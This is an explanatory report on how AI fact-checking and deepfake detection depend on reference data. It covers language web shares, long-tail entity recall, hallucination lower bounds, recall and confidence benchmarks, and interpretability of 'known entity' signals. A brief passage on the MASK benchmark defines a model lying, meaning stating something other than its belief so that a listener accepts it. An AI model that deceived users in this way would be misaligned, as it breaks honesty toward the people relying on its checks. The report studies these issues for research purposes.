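# How AI verification depends on reference data, and how it serves little-documented people, languages and situations

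## What AI verification compares against, and what makes a subject obscure

AI verification means using an AI system to check whether a claim is true, a recording is genuine, or an answer the system has just given is right. The system compares the item with reference data, which is material people have already collected, such as text, published fact-checks, labelled fakes or known recordings of a person.

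A data-poor subject is one about which little reference data exists. It can be a person, language, place, event or situation. Suppose a message accuses a head of state of steering a road contract to a cousin, and an attached voice note seems to contain the admission. Newspapers have covered the contract, encyclopaedias list the family, and hours of the leader's speeches are online. Now suppose the same accusation is made against a data-poor subject, such as a village official in south-western Nigeria, where people mostly speak Yoruba. It may matter just as much to the people on that road, but the official may appear in no article, and the voice note may be the only recording of that voice on the internet.

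### What a check can rest on

A check of the accusation can use a model's memory, retrieved documents, a detector trained on labelled examples, or known recordings of the accused.

A chatbot relies on memory when its search function is off. A large language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its numerical parameters come to store many of the facts in that text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that rare facts are at a disadvantage because training adjusts the parameters to reduce prediction error, so a fact's expected effect on them is proportional to how often it occurs. When the training text contains little about a subject, the model tends to hallucinate, producing plausible but false statements.

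Retrieval means fetching documents, by web search or from a database, for the model to use when it answers. When few documents about a subject exist, the search returns nothing, pages about a namesake, or only copies of the accusation being checked. A query for which little or no reliable material exists is called a data void.

A trained detector needs no information about the official. Its developers collect genuine and fake recordings, label each one, and train a program to tell the two groups apart. The program then scores the new voice note. If the collection included few Yoruba speakers or few recordings made on cheap phones, the detector has to rely on differences it learned from other material, and its error rate on recordings like this one is unknown.

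Software can also compare the disputed voice with known recordings of the official. It typically turns each recording into a list of numbers describing the voice and measures how different the lists are. If the only known recording is short and noisy, the software cannot easily distinguish a stranger from the official sounding different than usual. It cannot make the comparison at all without a known recording.

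A subject may have plenty of one of these resources and little or none of another. For example, a local radio host may have left thousands of hours of audio but almost no text, while a long-dead poet may have many biographies but no recordings.

### Kinds of obscurity and how to measure them

Badhe and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed definition of rare knowledge. Their survey sorts it into linguistic, cultural, specialist and temporal kinds. When someone checks a claim or a recording, the obscure part may be the language, the entity (a person, place, organisation or work), the situation, the recording format or the date. Each of these is measured differently, and some of the measures are better than others.

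**Language.** The usual measure of a language's resource level is its share of web text, usually taken from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web that many developers draw on for training text. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) sorts six languages by resource level using their shares in one crawl from early 2025. The last column below shows each share divided by Yoruba's.

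| Language | Share of the crawl | Pages for each Yoruba page |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43.37% | about 48,000 |
| Spanish | 4.64% | about 5,200 |
| French | 4.52% | about 5,000 |
| Arabic | 0.66% | about 730 |
| Hindi | 0.20% | about 220 |
| Yoruba | 0.0009% | 1 |

The English to Yoruba ratio is about 48,000 to 1 (43.37 / 0.0009), though the Yoruba figure is rounded to one significant digit, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 46,000 to 51,000. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, so its place in the table also shows that the amount of web text in a language only loosely follows its number of speakers. A low-resource language is one with little digital text or speech available for training and testing, though studies set the cut-off differently. Ojewale and colleagues put Hindi and Arabic in a middle band and call Yoruba extremely low-resource.

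The shares are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Common Crawl (2024) states that they cover only HTML pages, count each page under its main language, and depend on a program that can identify 160 languages. Languages outside those 160 get no figure. *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (Vaughan, 2025), a September 2025 list of languages whose web links needed review, gives 0.0094% for Welsh and 0.0014% for Maori but nothing for Sardinian, Buginese or Chokwe. Mandarin Chinese has no figure either, presumably because the program uses another label for it, so a missing figure does not prove that a language is scarce on the web.

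Even for the languages it covers, such a program makes mistakes, which affect small languages most. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, had native speakers label web text in 109 languages and concluded that earlier tests, run on cleaner text, overstate how well language identification works on the web. For many small languages, the identifiers have been trained on little but religious text. Rare errors can also inflate a small language's share. If a program mislabelled one English page in 100,000 as Yoruba, those errors alone would make up 0.0004% of the crawl, nearly half of Yoruba's reported share.

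Small shares also fluctuate sharply. *African languages just hit their highest-ever representation on the web*, a post by a University of Pretoria researcher about the January 2026 crawl, puts 29 African languages together at 0.057% of pages, against 42% for English. It also reports that Igbo grew by 124% and Tswana by 279% in one month. Changes in what the crawler visits are a likelier cause than a sudden increase in writing in these languages, so the shares are usable only as orders of magnitude.

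**Entity.** A few people and places appear very often in data (the head of the distribution), and many appear rarely (the tail). The easiest way to estimate where someone falls in this distribution is to count visits to their Wikipedia page. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used monthly page views because counting names in training text takes enormous computation and the developers of several leading models keep that text private. Page views correlate with what models have learned. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared them with the probability that 22 models assign to a name without context, and found an average rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 means an identical ordering and 0 means no relation.

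Where the training text has been published, researchers can instead count mentions in it directly. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) did this for 2,000 entities in the 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) behind the open OLMo models. Mention counts and page views correlated at about 0.76 across all the entities, but at only about 0.10 among the least-mentioned. Part of that fall is statistical, because correlations usually shrink within a narrow slice of the range, and the correlation also dropped among the most-mentioned entities, to 0.41. Still, page views are much better at separating well-known entities from obscure ones than at ranking the obscure ones.

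Counting how often a name appears can also mislead, because some facts about famous people are obscure. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, therefore count documents that contain both the subject of a question and its answer. If the question is where Dante was born, they count documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The method is rough. Of 300 such documents that the researchers read, a third contained enough to answer the question and a further 27% held something relevant. The counts were strongly correlated across five large text collections, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A fact that is rare in one collection is generally rare in the others, so a checker has reason to doubt that a second model, trained on different text, will supply a fact the first one lacks.

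The line between head and tail is a convention. *TailNLG* (Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues, 2026) counts the statements attached to each entity in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and defines the head as the top fifth of entities, which account for 80% of all statements. It computes the line separately for each category, such as artists. London and Google fall in the head, and the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel falls in the tail. Güzel still has a Wikidata entry, but the village official may have none and so would be missing from a sample drawn this way.

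**Rare situation.** A situation's rarity is measured by its prevalence, the share of all cases in which it occurs. If a disease affects one person in 50,000, a million patient records drawn at random will contain about 20 examples of it. Badhe and colleagues put rare diseases in this group, along with local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts. Prevalence describes the world rather than the data, so a very rare situation can still be thoroughly documented, as airliner crashes are.

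A voice note may be unusual because of its compression, sampling rate, background noise or short length. The natural measure of how unusual it is would be the share of the detector's training examples recorded under the same conditions. Users can seldom work out that share, because developers often do not publish a breakdown of their training data. Their remaining option is to test the detector on similar recordings of known origin.

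**Recent event.** A model's training text ends at a cutoff date, so recency is the time between that date and the event. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) treats an event as out of a model's reach only if it falls after that model's own cutoff. For a system with web search, recency is the time since the event, because someone must write about it and a search engine must index the page. By either measure, a head of state's resignation an hour ago is obscure too. Web search can find it within the day, but the village official's resignation may never reach the web. Badhe and colleagues note an opposite case, older history that people now seldom discuss online.

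### Honesty, accuracy and deception

A checking system is honest if it asserts only what it has grounds for and otherwise abstains, meaning that it refuses to answer or give a verdict. Şenol and colleagues define honesty similarly, but also ask a system to qualify whatever is uncertain. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) calls this epistemic honesty and distinguishes it from interactive honesty, which concerns consistent and ethical behaviour.

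Honesty in this sense differs from accuracy. If a model with no information about the village official answers that the official has a cousin in the building trade, the answer is dishonest even if it happens to be right. A model can also give an honest but inaccurate answer by repeating a careful newspaper report that is later corrected.

It also differs from deliberate deception. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's belief *B*, its statement *S* and the truth *T*. The model is inaccurate when *B* ≠ *T*. It lies when *S* ≠ *B* and it intends the listener to accept *S*. Whether language models believe anything is disputed, so the researchers infer belief from behaviour. They ask a neutral question several times and, if the answers disagree, record that the model has no belief. That outcome is quite likely for a data-poor subject. The model then has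 no *B* to contradict, so by this definition it cannot lie about the village official, even if it badly misleads the person asking. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that a definition of honesty based on belief cannot be applied in practice where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true.

A definition through grounds avoids that trouble, at the price of another. Someone has to decide in advance which questions the system has grounds to answer. Şenol and colleagues assemble questions that they expect to lie beyond a model's knowledge and sort the replies into abstentions, hedged answers, plain correct answers and plain wrong answers. From *n* replies they compute two scores:

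restraint = 1 − (plain correct + plain wrong) / *n*

hallucination resistance = 1 − plain wrong / *n*

With 60 abstentions or hedges, 15 unhedged correct answers and 25 unhedged wrong ones, restraint is 0.60 and hallucination resistance is 0.75. The 15 correct answers account for the whole difference. Some may be lucky guesses, which should lose marks. But some of the questions concern obscure true facts that a model might have learned, and a well-founded answer to one of these also lowers the restraint score.

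A system that abstained from every case would get full marks on both scores but be useless. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) therefore requires a model to answer what it knows as well as admit what it doesn't know. Two other measures help check this. Coverage is the share of cases a system answers, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those cases. A system that answers 40 out of 100 claims and gets 36 right has 40% coverage and 90% selective accuracy.

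### Error rates, AUROC and calibration

Detectors usually return a score, and a user turns the score into a verdict by choosing a threshold. A false alarm is a genuine item that the detector flags as fake, and a miss is a fake that it does not flag. In one example, a detector scores eight voice notes from 0 to 100, where a higher score means more likely fake, and flags any note at or above the threshold. The four fakes score 80, 70, 60 and 30, and the four genuine notes score 65, 40, 20 and 10.

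| Threshold | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 50 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 70 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally frequent, and a lower rate is better. Here it is 25%, at a threshold of 50.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random fake above a random genuine item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The eight notes form 16 pairs of one fake and one genuine note. The fake scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81.

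A detector with a good AUROC can still give wrong verdicts on unfamiliar material. Suppose an unusual phone codec adds 15 points to every score. The scores stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but at the old threshold of 50 the detector now flags two of the four genuine notes instead of one.

The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common fakes are. If 100 notes in 10,000 are fake, and a detector misses 5% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine notes, it catches 95 fakes and flags 495 genuine notes, so about five alarms in six are false.

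A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be correct. An overall figure can hide poor calibration on obscure subjects. For example, a model might answer 100 questions at 80% confidence, 90 about well-known people and 10 about obscure ones. If it gets 76 of the 90 and 4 of the 10 right, it looks perfectly calibrated overall, even though it is right only 40% of the time about the obscure people. Separate figures for each stratum, a group of test cases with a similar level of documentation, would show the difference.

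## Asking a model about a little-known subject

In 2022 Kandpal and colleagues found that models answer questions from memory more accurately when their training data contains more documents relevant to the question. Within BLOOM, a family of open models, each tenfold increase in parameters improved accuracy on rare facts by a similar amount. *When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about entities of varying popularity, and found that models answered reliably from memory only about the popular ones.

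PopQA is still hard for small models. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) tested eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 PopQA questions. The best model answered 28.0% correctly and the worst 13.8%.

### Why facts without a pattern cause errors

A model can learn that 572 is smaller than 120,523 without having seen the two numbers together, because one rule covers all such comparisons. No rule gives a person's birthday, so if it is missing from the training text, the rest of the text does not help a model work it out. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts arbitrary. They prove that a well-calibrated base model (one trained to predict text, with no further training as an assistant) will state some of these facts wrongly even if everything in its training text is true.

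The size of the error depends on the singleton rate, the share of training statements whose subject comes up only once. Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Two hundred people have their birthday stated once, and the other 800 statements give the birthdays of 50 celebrities, 16 times each. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, because it is a share of statements. The share of people who appear only once is much higher, at 200 of 250, or 80%.

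The singleton rate matters because it estimates how much the training text has missed. The idea comes from Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Say that one person's birthday makes up a share *q* of all the birthday statements people write, and that the training text is a random sample of *N* of them. The chance that this person appears exactly once is *Nq*(1 − *q*)^(*N*−1). Adding this up over everyone and dividing by *N* gives the expected singleton rate:

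Σ *q*(1 − *q*)^(*N*−1)

The chance that the next statement concerns someone absent from the sample is:

Σ *q*(1 − *q*)^*N*

Each term in the second sum is the matching term in the first multiplied by 1 − *q*, and 1 − *q* is almost 1 for anyone rarely mentioned. So if the singleton rate is 20%, about one in five new birthday statements will be about someone who does not appear in the model's training data.

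A base model learns to produce statements in roughly the proportions in which people write them. If a fifth of birthday statements concern unseen people, then about a fifth of the model's own will too, and for each of those people it has one right date and 364 wrong ones to choose from. Almost all of that fifth will be false. Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with at least 99% probability for a training set of *n* documents:

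hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√*n*

Miscalibration here measures how much the model's probabilities of producing statements differ from the statements' real frequencies. It is unrelated to the confidence a chatbot expresses to a user. The last two terms are small when false statements vastly outnumber true ones and the training set is large.

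### From producing statements to classifying them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar lower bound from a more general argument, which also covers models that answer users' questions and can say "I don't know". The paper shows that producing valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from errors.

All plausible statements can be divided into a valid set *V* and an error set *E*, containing |*V*| and |*E*| statements. In a classification test called Is-It-Valid, half of the items are valid statements from the training distribution, and half are picked at random from *E*. Any language model can take this test by labeling a statement valid if the model's probability of producing it is above 1/|*E*|, and an error otherwise. The model can mislabel an error as valid or a valid statement as an error.

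- It may label errors as valid. If it does so for a share *a* of the errors, it produces those errors with a total probability above *a*, because each one has a probability above 1/|*E*|.
- It may label valid statements as errors. If it does so for a share *b* of the valid items, a calibrated model also devotes a share *b* of its own output to statements at or below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that output, since there are |*V*| of them with a probability of at most 1/|*E*| each. The remainder consists of errors.

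The misclassification rate is (*a* + *b*)/2, because each half of the test counts equally. Adding the two lots of errors gives:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here δ is the model's miscalibration at the threshold. Training tends to keep δ small because, if the model put too much or too little total probability above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, and training favors such improvements.

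No classifier can learn the birthdays of people missing from the training text, so the misclassification rate for birthdays cannot be low. For *N* training examples and *W* wrong answers per question, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, each birthday has 364 possible wrong dates, and the base model is perfectly calibrated, its minimum error rate is 7.7% with a million training examples, 18.0% with 100 million and 19.3% with 10 billion. This is the basis for the rule of thumb that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of birthday facts appear once.

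A model can come close to that floor by memorising every birthday in its training text and guessing the rest. All its errors then concern people whose birthdays were missing from the text, not those whose birthdays appeared once. The 20% is also an average that assumes people are asked about as often as they come up in the text. A random guess about one unseen person, such as the village official, is wrong 364 times in 365.

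### What the bound assumes

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no false statements, that each fact has only one wording, and that users ask about subjects in the same proportions as the training text covers them. Conditions are harder for real models in all three respects, so Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates in practice. The theorem also treats each right answer as a random draw, unrelated to any other fact. This assumption can make the bound too high, because many facts about obscure people follow patterns. A Yoruba surname is good evidence of someone's likely first language but almost no evidence of their birthday, so the bound fits the birthday much better.

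The floor applies to base models, and a system that abstains can avoid it. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. The theorem also covers only information from the training examples, so it sets no floor for a model that finds the official's birthday on a web page. Developers train base models further before release, partly to reduce hallucination. Yet the released model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when the researchers asked it three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. They partly blame tests that give no credit for "I don't know", because guessing on those tests can only raise the score.

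Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that bad calibration alone does not free a model from these errors. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, if a model produces statements that its training data do not contain, and the data give no reason to believe one unseen statement over another, some of those statements will very probably be false, whether or not the model is calibrated. Collecting more text does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

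### Limited capacity

The singleton argument does not explain every invented fact. Kalai and Vempala point out that published articles usually appear many times online, in reference lists, indexes and their authors' CVs, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Models still became notorious for inventing them. One explanation Kalai and Vempala suggest is that a model has limited capacity and must fit article titles into the same parameters as everything else it learns.

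Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, provide a test of this. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from broad fields with millions of publications to narrow subjects with fewer than 50. An automated system looked up about 8,900 references and scored their titles, authors, years, venues and identifiers. For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, the researchers fitted this curve:

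quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

*P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of publications on the topic, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. The S-shaped function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The curve accounts for 60% of the variation across four model families. Within single families, model size and topic together account for 74% to 94%.

Near the middle of the curve, ten times as many parameters adds about 0.22 to the quality score in the Llama family, and ten times as many publications on a topic adds about 0.08. At those rates, a model needs roughly 2.3 times as many parameters to do equally well on a topic with a tenth as many publications (10^(0.08/0.224) ≈ 2.3).

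The researchers propose that a model stores more facts than it has independent directions to represent them, so the facts overlap and interfere with each other during recall. Frequent facts have a strong enough signal to be recalled despite the interference, but rare ones don't unless a larger model spreads the facts further apart. The data fit this explanation but don't rule out others. The number of publications on a topic is also an ambiguous measure, because a model asked for any ten references can pick the ten most famous on a broad topic but has little choice on a topic with 40 publications.

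### Rivers, disasters and cars

Most tests of recall require a single fact, but people often ask a chatbot to tell them about a subject, which takes a longer answer. *The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) tested such answers with RiDiC, a dataset of 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models.

The researchers took every member of each class that has an English Wikipedia page and ranked them by page views in 2024. They then split each ranking into a head, torso and tail that each received a third of the views. The heads are very small, and the one for rivers contains 81 of 40,914 rivers, or 0.2%. Where they could, they sampled 100 entities from the head, 200 from the torso and 700 from the tail, spread across continents. The heads for rivers and disasters had only 81 and 20 usable members, so they took all of these and drew more from the tail.

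The Yangtze is in the head, while the tail includes the Pequonnock River in Connecticut. The 1977 Vrancea earthquake in Romania is also in the tail, though it is not obscure. The researchers left out unfinished articles and pages under 200 characters because they needed text to check answers against. The tail therefore contains only fairly well-documented subjects.

GPT-5 and two much smaller models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, wrote about each entity in English. They also wrote in Chinese about the 1,838 entities with a Chinese Wikipedia page. A checking program split each answer into about 20 to 35 statements and used a language model to compare them with Wikipedia. The table gives the share of statements that the entity's own page supported.

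| Subject | Model | English head | English torso | English tail | Chinese head | Chinese tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | GPT-5 | 74% | 63% | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| Rivers | Llama | 58% | 42% | 25% | 39% | 15% |
| Rivers | Qwen | 61% | 45% | 27% | 43% | 18% |
| Disasters | GPT-5 | 88% | 85% | 63% | 45% | 39% |
| Disasters | Llama | 72% | 70% | 43% | 48% | 27% |
| Disasters | Qwen | 74% | 70% | 42% | 45% | 27% |
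| Cars | GPT-5 | 77% | 72% | 63% | 45% | 40% |
| Cars | Llama | 53% | 48% | 32% | 33% | 18% |
| Cars | Qwen | 58% | 49% | 35% | 40% | 23% |

In English, every model scored lower on little-known subjects than on well-known ones in all three classes. The gap was 14 to 25 percentage points for GPT-5 and 21 to 33 for Llama. Continent had a less consistent effect than popularity. For example, GPT-5 scored 55% on African rivers and 45% on European ones.

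An unsupported statement may still be true, because the entity's page may leave the fact out. Such omissions are more likely on a short page about an obscure river. When the researchers let the checker use Wikipedia search results as well, GPT-5's gap between head and tail shrank to between 8 and 14 points. But most of the change came from lower scores in the head, probably because less relevant passages crowded out useful ones. The true size of GPT-5's gap is therefore uncertain.

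Braslavski and colleagues compared the river lengths in the models' English answers with those in Wikidata, a check that doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. GPT-5's average error was 10% for head rivers and 17% for tail rivers. Llama's rose from 7% to 63%, and Qwen's from 3% to 80%. One bad reference value can distort these averages. Wikidata, for example, gave the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long, while Wikipedia had 156. GPT-5 gave 420 lengths to check for tail rivers, against about 500 for each of the other models, so its average may leave out some of the hardest cases.

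The Chinese scores are almost all lower, but they are weaker evidence. On facts translated into Chinese, the checker marked 53.9% as supported, while human judges had accepted 61.7%. Giving the checker more Chinese pages cut GPT-5's overall river score from 38% to 20%, even though the answers had not changed. The popularity groups are also based on English page views. For disasters, these have a correlation of only 0.16 with Chinese page views, so a disaster in the tail may be well known to Chinese readers. GPT-5's gap of only 6 points on Chinese disasters is therefore poor evidence that it knows obscure disasters nearly as well as famous ones.

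### Whether larger models have closed the gap

Larger models know more obscure facts but still miss many. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) measured this with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, though Li later removed 89 that were ambiguous or wrong. Many of the harder questions ask when a minor institution was founded or what a little-cited computer scientist works on. The tiers are based on which of six models, ordered by increasing size, can answer a question. For example, a question belongs to the fourth tier if the fourth model answers it and the third does not. The seventh tier contains questions that even the strongest of the six, Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed to answer.

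Across 93 open models, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 points to overall accuracy. The gain was 7 points in the easiest tier, where most models already did well, 30 in the fourth and only 2 in the seventh. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size improved by 0.13 points a month, too little to distinguish from zero. Li's explanation is that better training can compress a skill such as arithmetic, but a model has to store each arbitrary fact separately.

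The leading closed models can answer questions about more obscure subjects. GPT-5 answered 44% of sixth-tier questions correctly, and GPT-5.5, released in 2026, answered 67%. The best models got only about 22% to 28% right in the seventh tier, and Li attributes part of that to lucky guesses. Overall, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%.

Some of this pattern was inevitable, because Li sorted the questions into tiers by which models could answer them. The tiers measure how difficult questions are for models, which is only an indirect measure of how well documented a subject is. Li also scores "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Claude Opus's score fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8, which Li attributes mainly to more frequent refusals.

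Developers' own tests of overall recall give similar results. On *100Q-Hard*, Anthropic's internal set of difficult factual questions, Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% correctly without search, against 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online account of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was unsure on 12.9% and wrong on the remaining 27%.

A model that knows more facts does not always make fewer errors. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for recall on the AA-Omniscience test but 15th at avoiding wrong answers when it could have abstained. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 gave more correct and more incorrect answers than Mythos 5 on questions without search, because it abstained less often. Its net score was slightly lower. These overall scores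 do not separate well-known subjects from obscure ones, so they cannot show whether the gap between the two has changed.

The evidence suggests that larger models have narrowed the gap for subjects with a decent Wikipedia article, and that the worst failures now occur with more obscure subjects. GPT-5's English gap on RiDiC was smaller than Llama's in all three classes, though the two models differ in more than size. Making open models larger has so far helped very little with facts as obscure as those in Li's seventh tier.

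### Facts a model stores but does not produce

A wrong answer does not prove that a model lacks the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and distinguished between storing a fact and being able to recall it.

To test storage, they gave a model the passage leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two in each direction. For example, a question in one direction might be where the band Oasis played its first show, and a question in the other might be which band first played at the Boardwalk club. To pass the recall test, a model had to get all four right more than half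 the time.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall a quarter to a third of them. The researchers compared Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages with its results on facts from the least-viewed fifth.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
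| Stored facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |

Multiplying the two rows gives the share of facts that the model both stored and recalled, which is about 84% for popular facts and 60% for rare ones. Most of this 24-point gap comes from recall, since the gap would have been only about 4 points if rare facts had differed from popular ones only in storage.

The storage test is easier to pass than the recall test, so the results exaggerate the gap between what a model stores and what it can recall. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on one of two tasks, but it counts as recalled only if the model answers all four questions correctly. The passage might also help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts.

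Letting a model reason before it answers helps it recall some of the facts it has stored but would otherwise miss. With reasoning on, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 20.1 points more of its stored rare facts and 11.3 points more of its stored popular ones, which cut the gap in recall from about 21 points to 12.5. Li's results also suggest that reasoning helps mainly when the model has relevant knowledge to retrieve. Reasoning raised accuracy in 18 of 30 comparisons, helping most in the middle tiers and not at all in the seventh.

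Ruscio and Thompson looked inside the smaller models they tested on PopQA for correct answers that the models had failed to produce. Each layer of a model turns the question into a new internal state before the model produces the first token of its answer. The researchers checked whether the correct first token stood out in the middle layers against the first tokens of up to eight wrong answers of the same kind, such as other cities. It did in 23% to 43% of failures, depending on the model and the method of reading the layers. One method, a trained probe, found the correct token in 27% to 31% of failures. A control probe trained on random labels flagged 10% to 15%, so chance accounts for part of the result.

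They then edited the final internal state to give the correct token as much support as correct answers typically receive. The model chose that token in 83% to 92% of all failures, but the full answer was correct in only 30% to 38%. The edit also requires the right answer, so nobody could use it to check an unknown fact.

Whether a model recalls a stored fact can depend on how the question is formatted. In each model, Ruscio and Thompson found between 18 and 45 cases where the same question succeeded with one layout or instruction and failed with another. Copying part of the internal state from the successful attempt into the failed one usually restored the correct first token, while copying it from a different question rarely did. Calderon and colleagues found that wording had no significant effect on average, so rewording a question may recover one answer and lose another.

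It is therefore worth switching on reasoning and supplying any available context when asking about the village official, though neither helps much if the training text never mentioned the official. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, models built for reasoning used it to recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not directly recall, and only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. Some of the correct answers about unstored facts may be educated guesses, which the person asking cannot tell apart from memory.

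## Reading a model's expressions of doubt

A model that knows nothing about the village official can still be honest by declining to answer or stating low confidence. Users can rely on these signals only if a model expresses more doubt where it knows less. Tests suggest that models decline more often on obscure subjects, but not by enough to offset their higher error rates there. Their stated confidence is a worse guide and sometimes does not fall at all on these subjects.

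### How a model registers a familiar name

Researchers can observe part of the mechanism behind a model's "I don't know". Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied it with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal state into thousands of separate signals, few of which are active at once. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then scored each signal by taking the share of known entities that activated it and subtracting the share of unknown entities that did.

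Some signals responded almost only to known entities and others almost only to unknown ones, across all four categories. One signal was active for the film *12 Angry Men*, and another for the invented title *20 Angry Men*.

Changing these signals changed the answers. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" signal in the smallest model, it refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, but it also refused to say where LeBron James was born. When they strengthened the "known" signal, the model invented a birth date for a made-up player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The "unknown" signal also made later layers attend less to the name, which makes it harder for them to retrieve facts about it.

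Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku completed a sentence about an unknown "Michael Batkin" with the claim that he plays pickleball when used as a plain text predictor, but its output as an assistant was an apology that it could find no record of him. The researchers traced the apology to signals that favour declining to answer, which are active by default whenever Haiku acts as an assistant and become stronger when a name is unfamiliar. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other signals that suppress them. When the researchers switched on the familiar-name signals for Batkin, Haiku named a sport seemingly at random, in one case chess.

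This arrangement fails when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. His name had activated some of the familiar-name signals, though more weakly than Jordan's did. When the researchers suppressed those signals strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. It also declined, without intervention, when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who worked on the study.

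If a model's doubt depends more on whether it recognizes a name than on whether it knows the fact, the riskiest subjects may be the partly documented ones. If the village official's name appears nowhere, the model should keep its default doubt. A regional politician whose name appears in many lists of candidates may be familiar enough to switch off that doubt, even if nobody has described the politician's career.

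No one knows how often this causes errors. Lindsey and colleagues present selected successes, and estimate that their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try. Some of their interventions failed. For example, strengthening the unfamiliar-name signals did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, so the signals they found are only part of the explanation.

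### Questions about things that do not exist

A direct way to test whether a model expresses doubt is to ask it about something nobody could know. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) contains 62,411 concepts invented for this purpose. Of these, 36,901 are technical terms and the rest are names of events, works and places.

Their program made terms by replacing half of the words in a real term with words from other terms, or with blends such as "entermolecule", from "enteric" and "macromolecule". "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". The program made names by joining a common pattern, such as "Battle for", to a rarer word from the same category, giving "Battle for Wagner". It then searched a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens and discarded every phrase that appeared there.

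The researchers asked whether each concept exists, what it means, and when and where it arose. They used a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify whether each reply abstained, and counted every reply that didn't abstain as a hallucination. The table gives hallucination rates for a sample of 1,200 invented names.

| Model | Does X exist? | What is X? | When was X? | Where was X? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
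| Llama 3, 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 8% | 24% | 16% | 36% |
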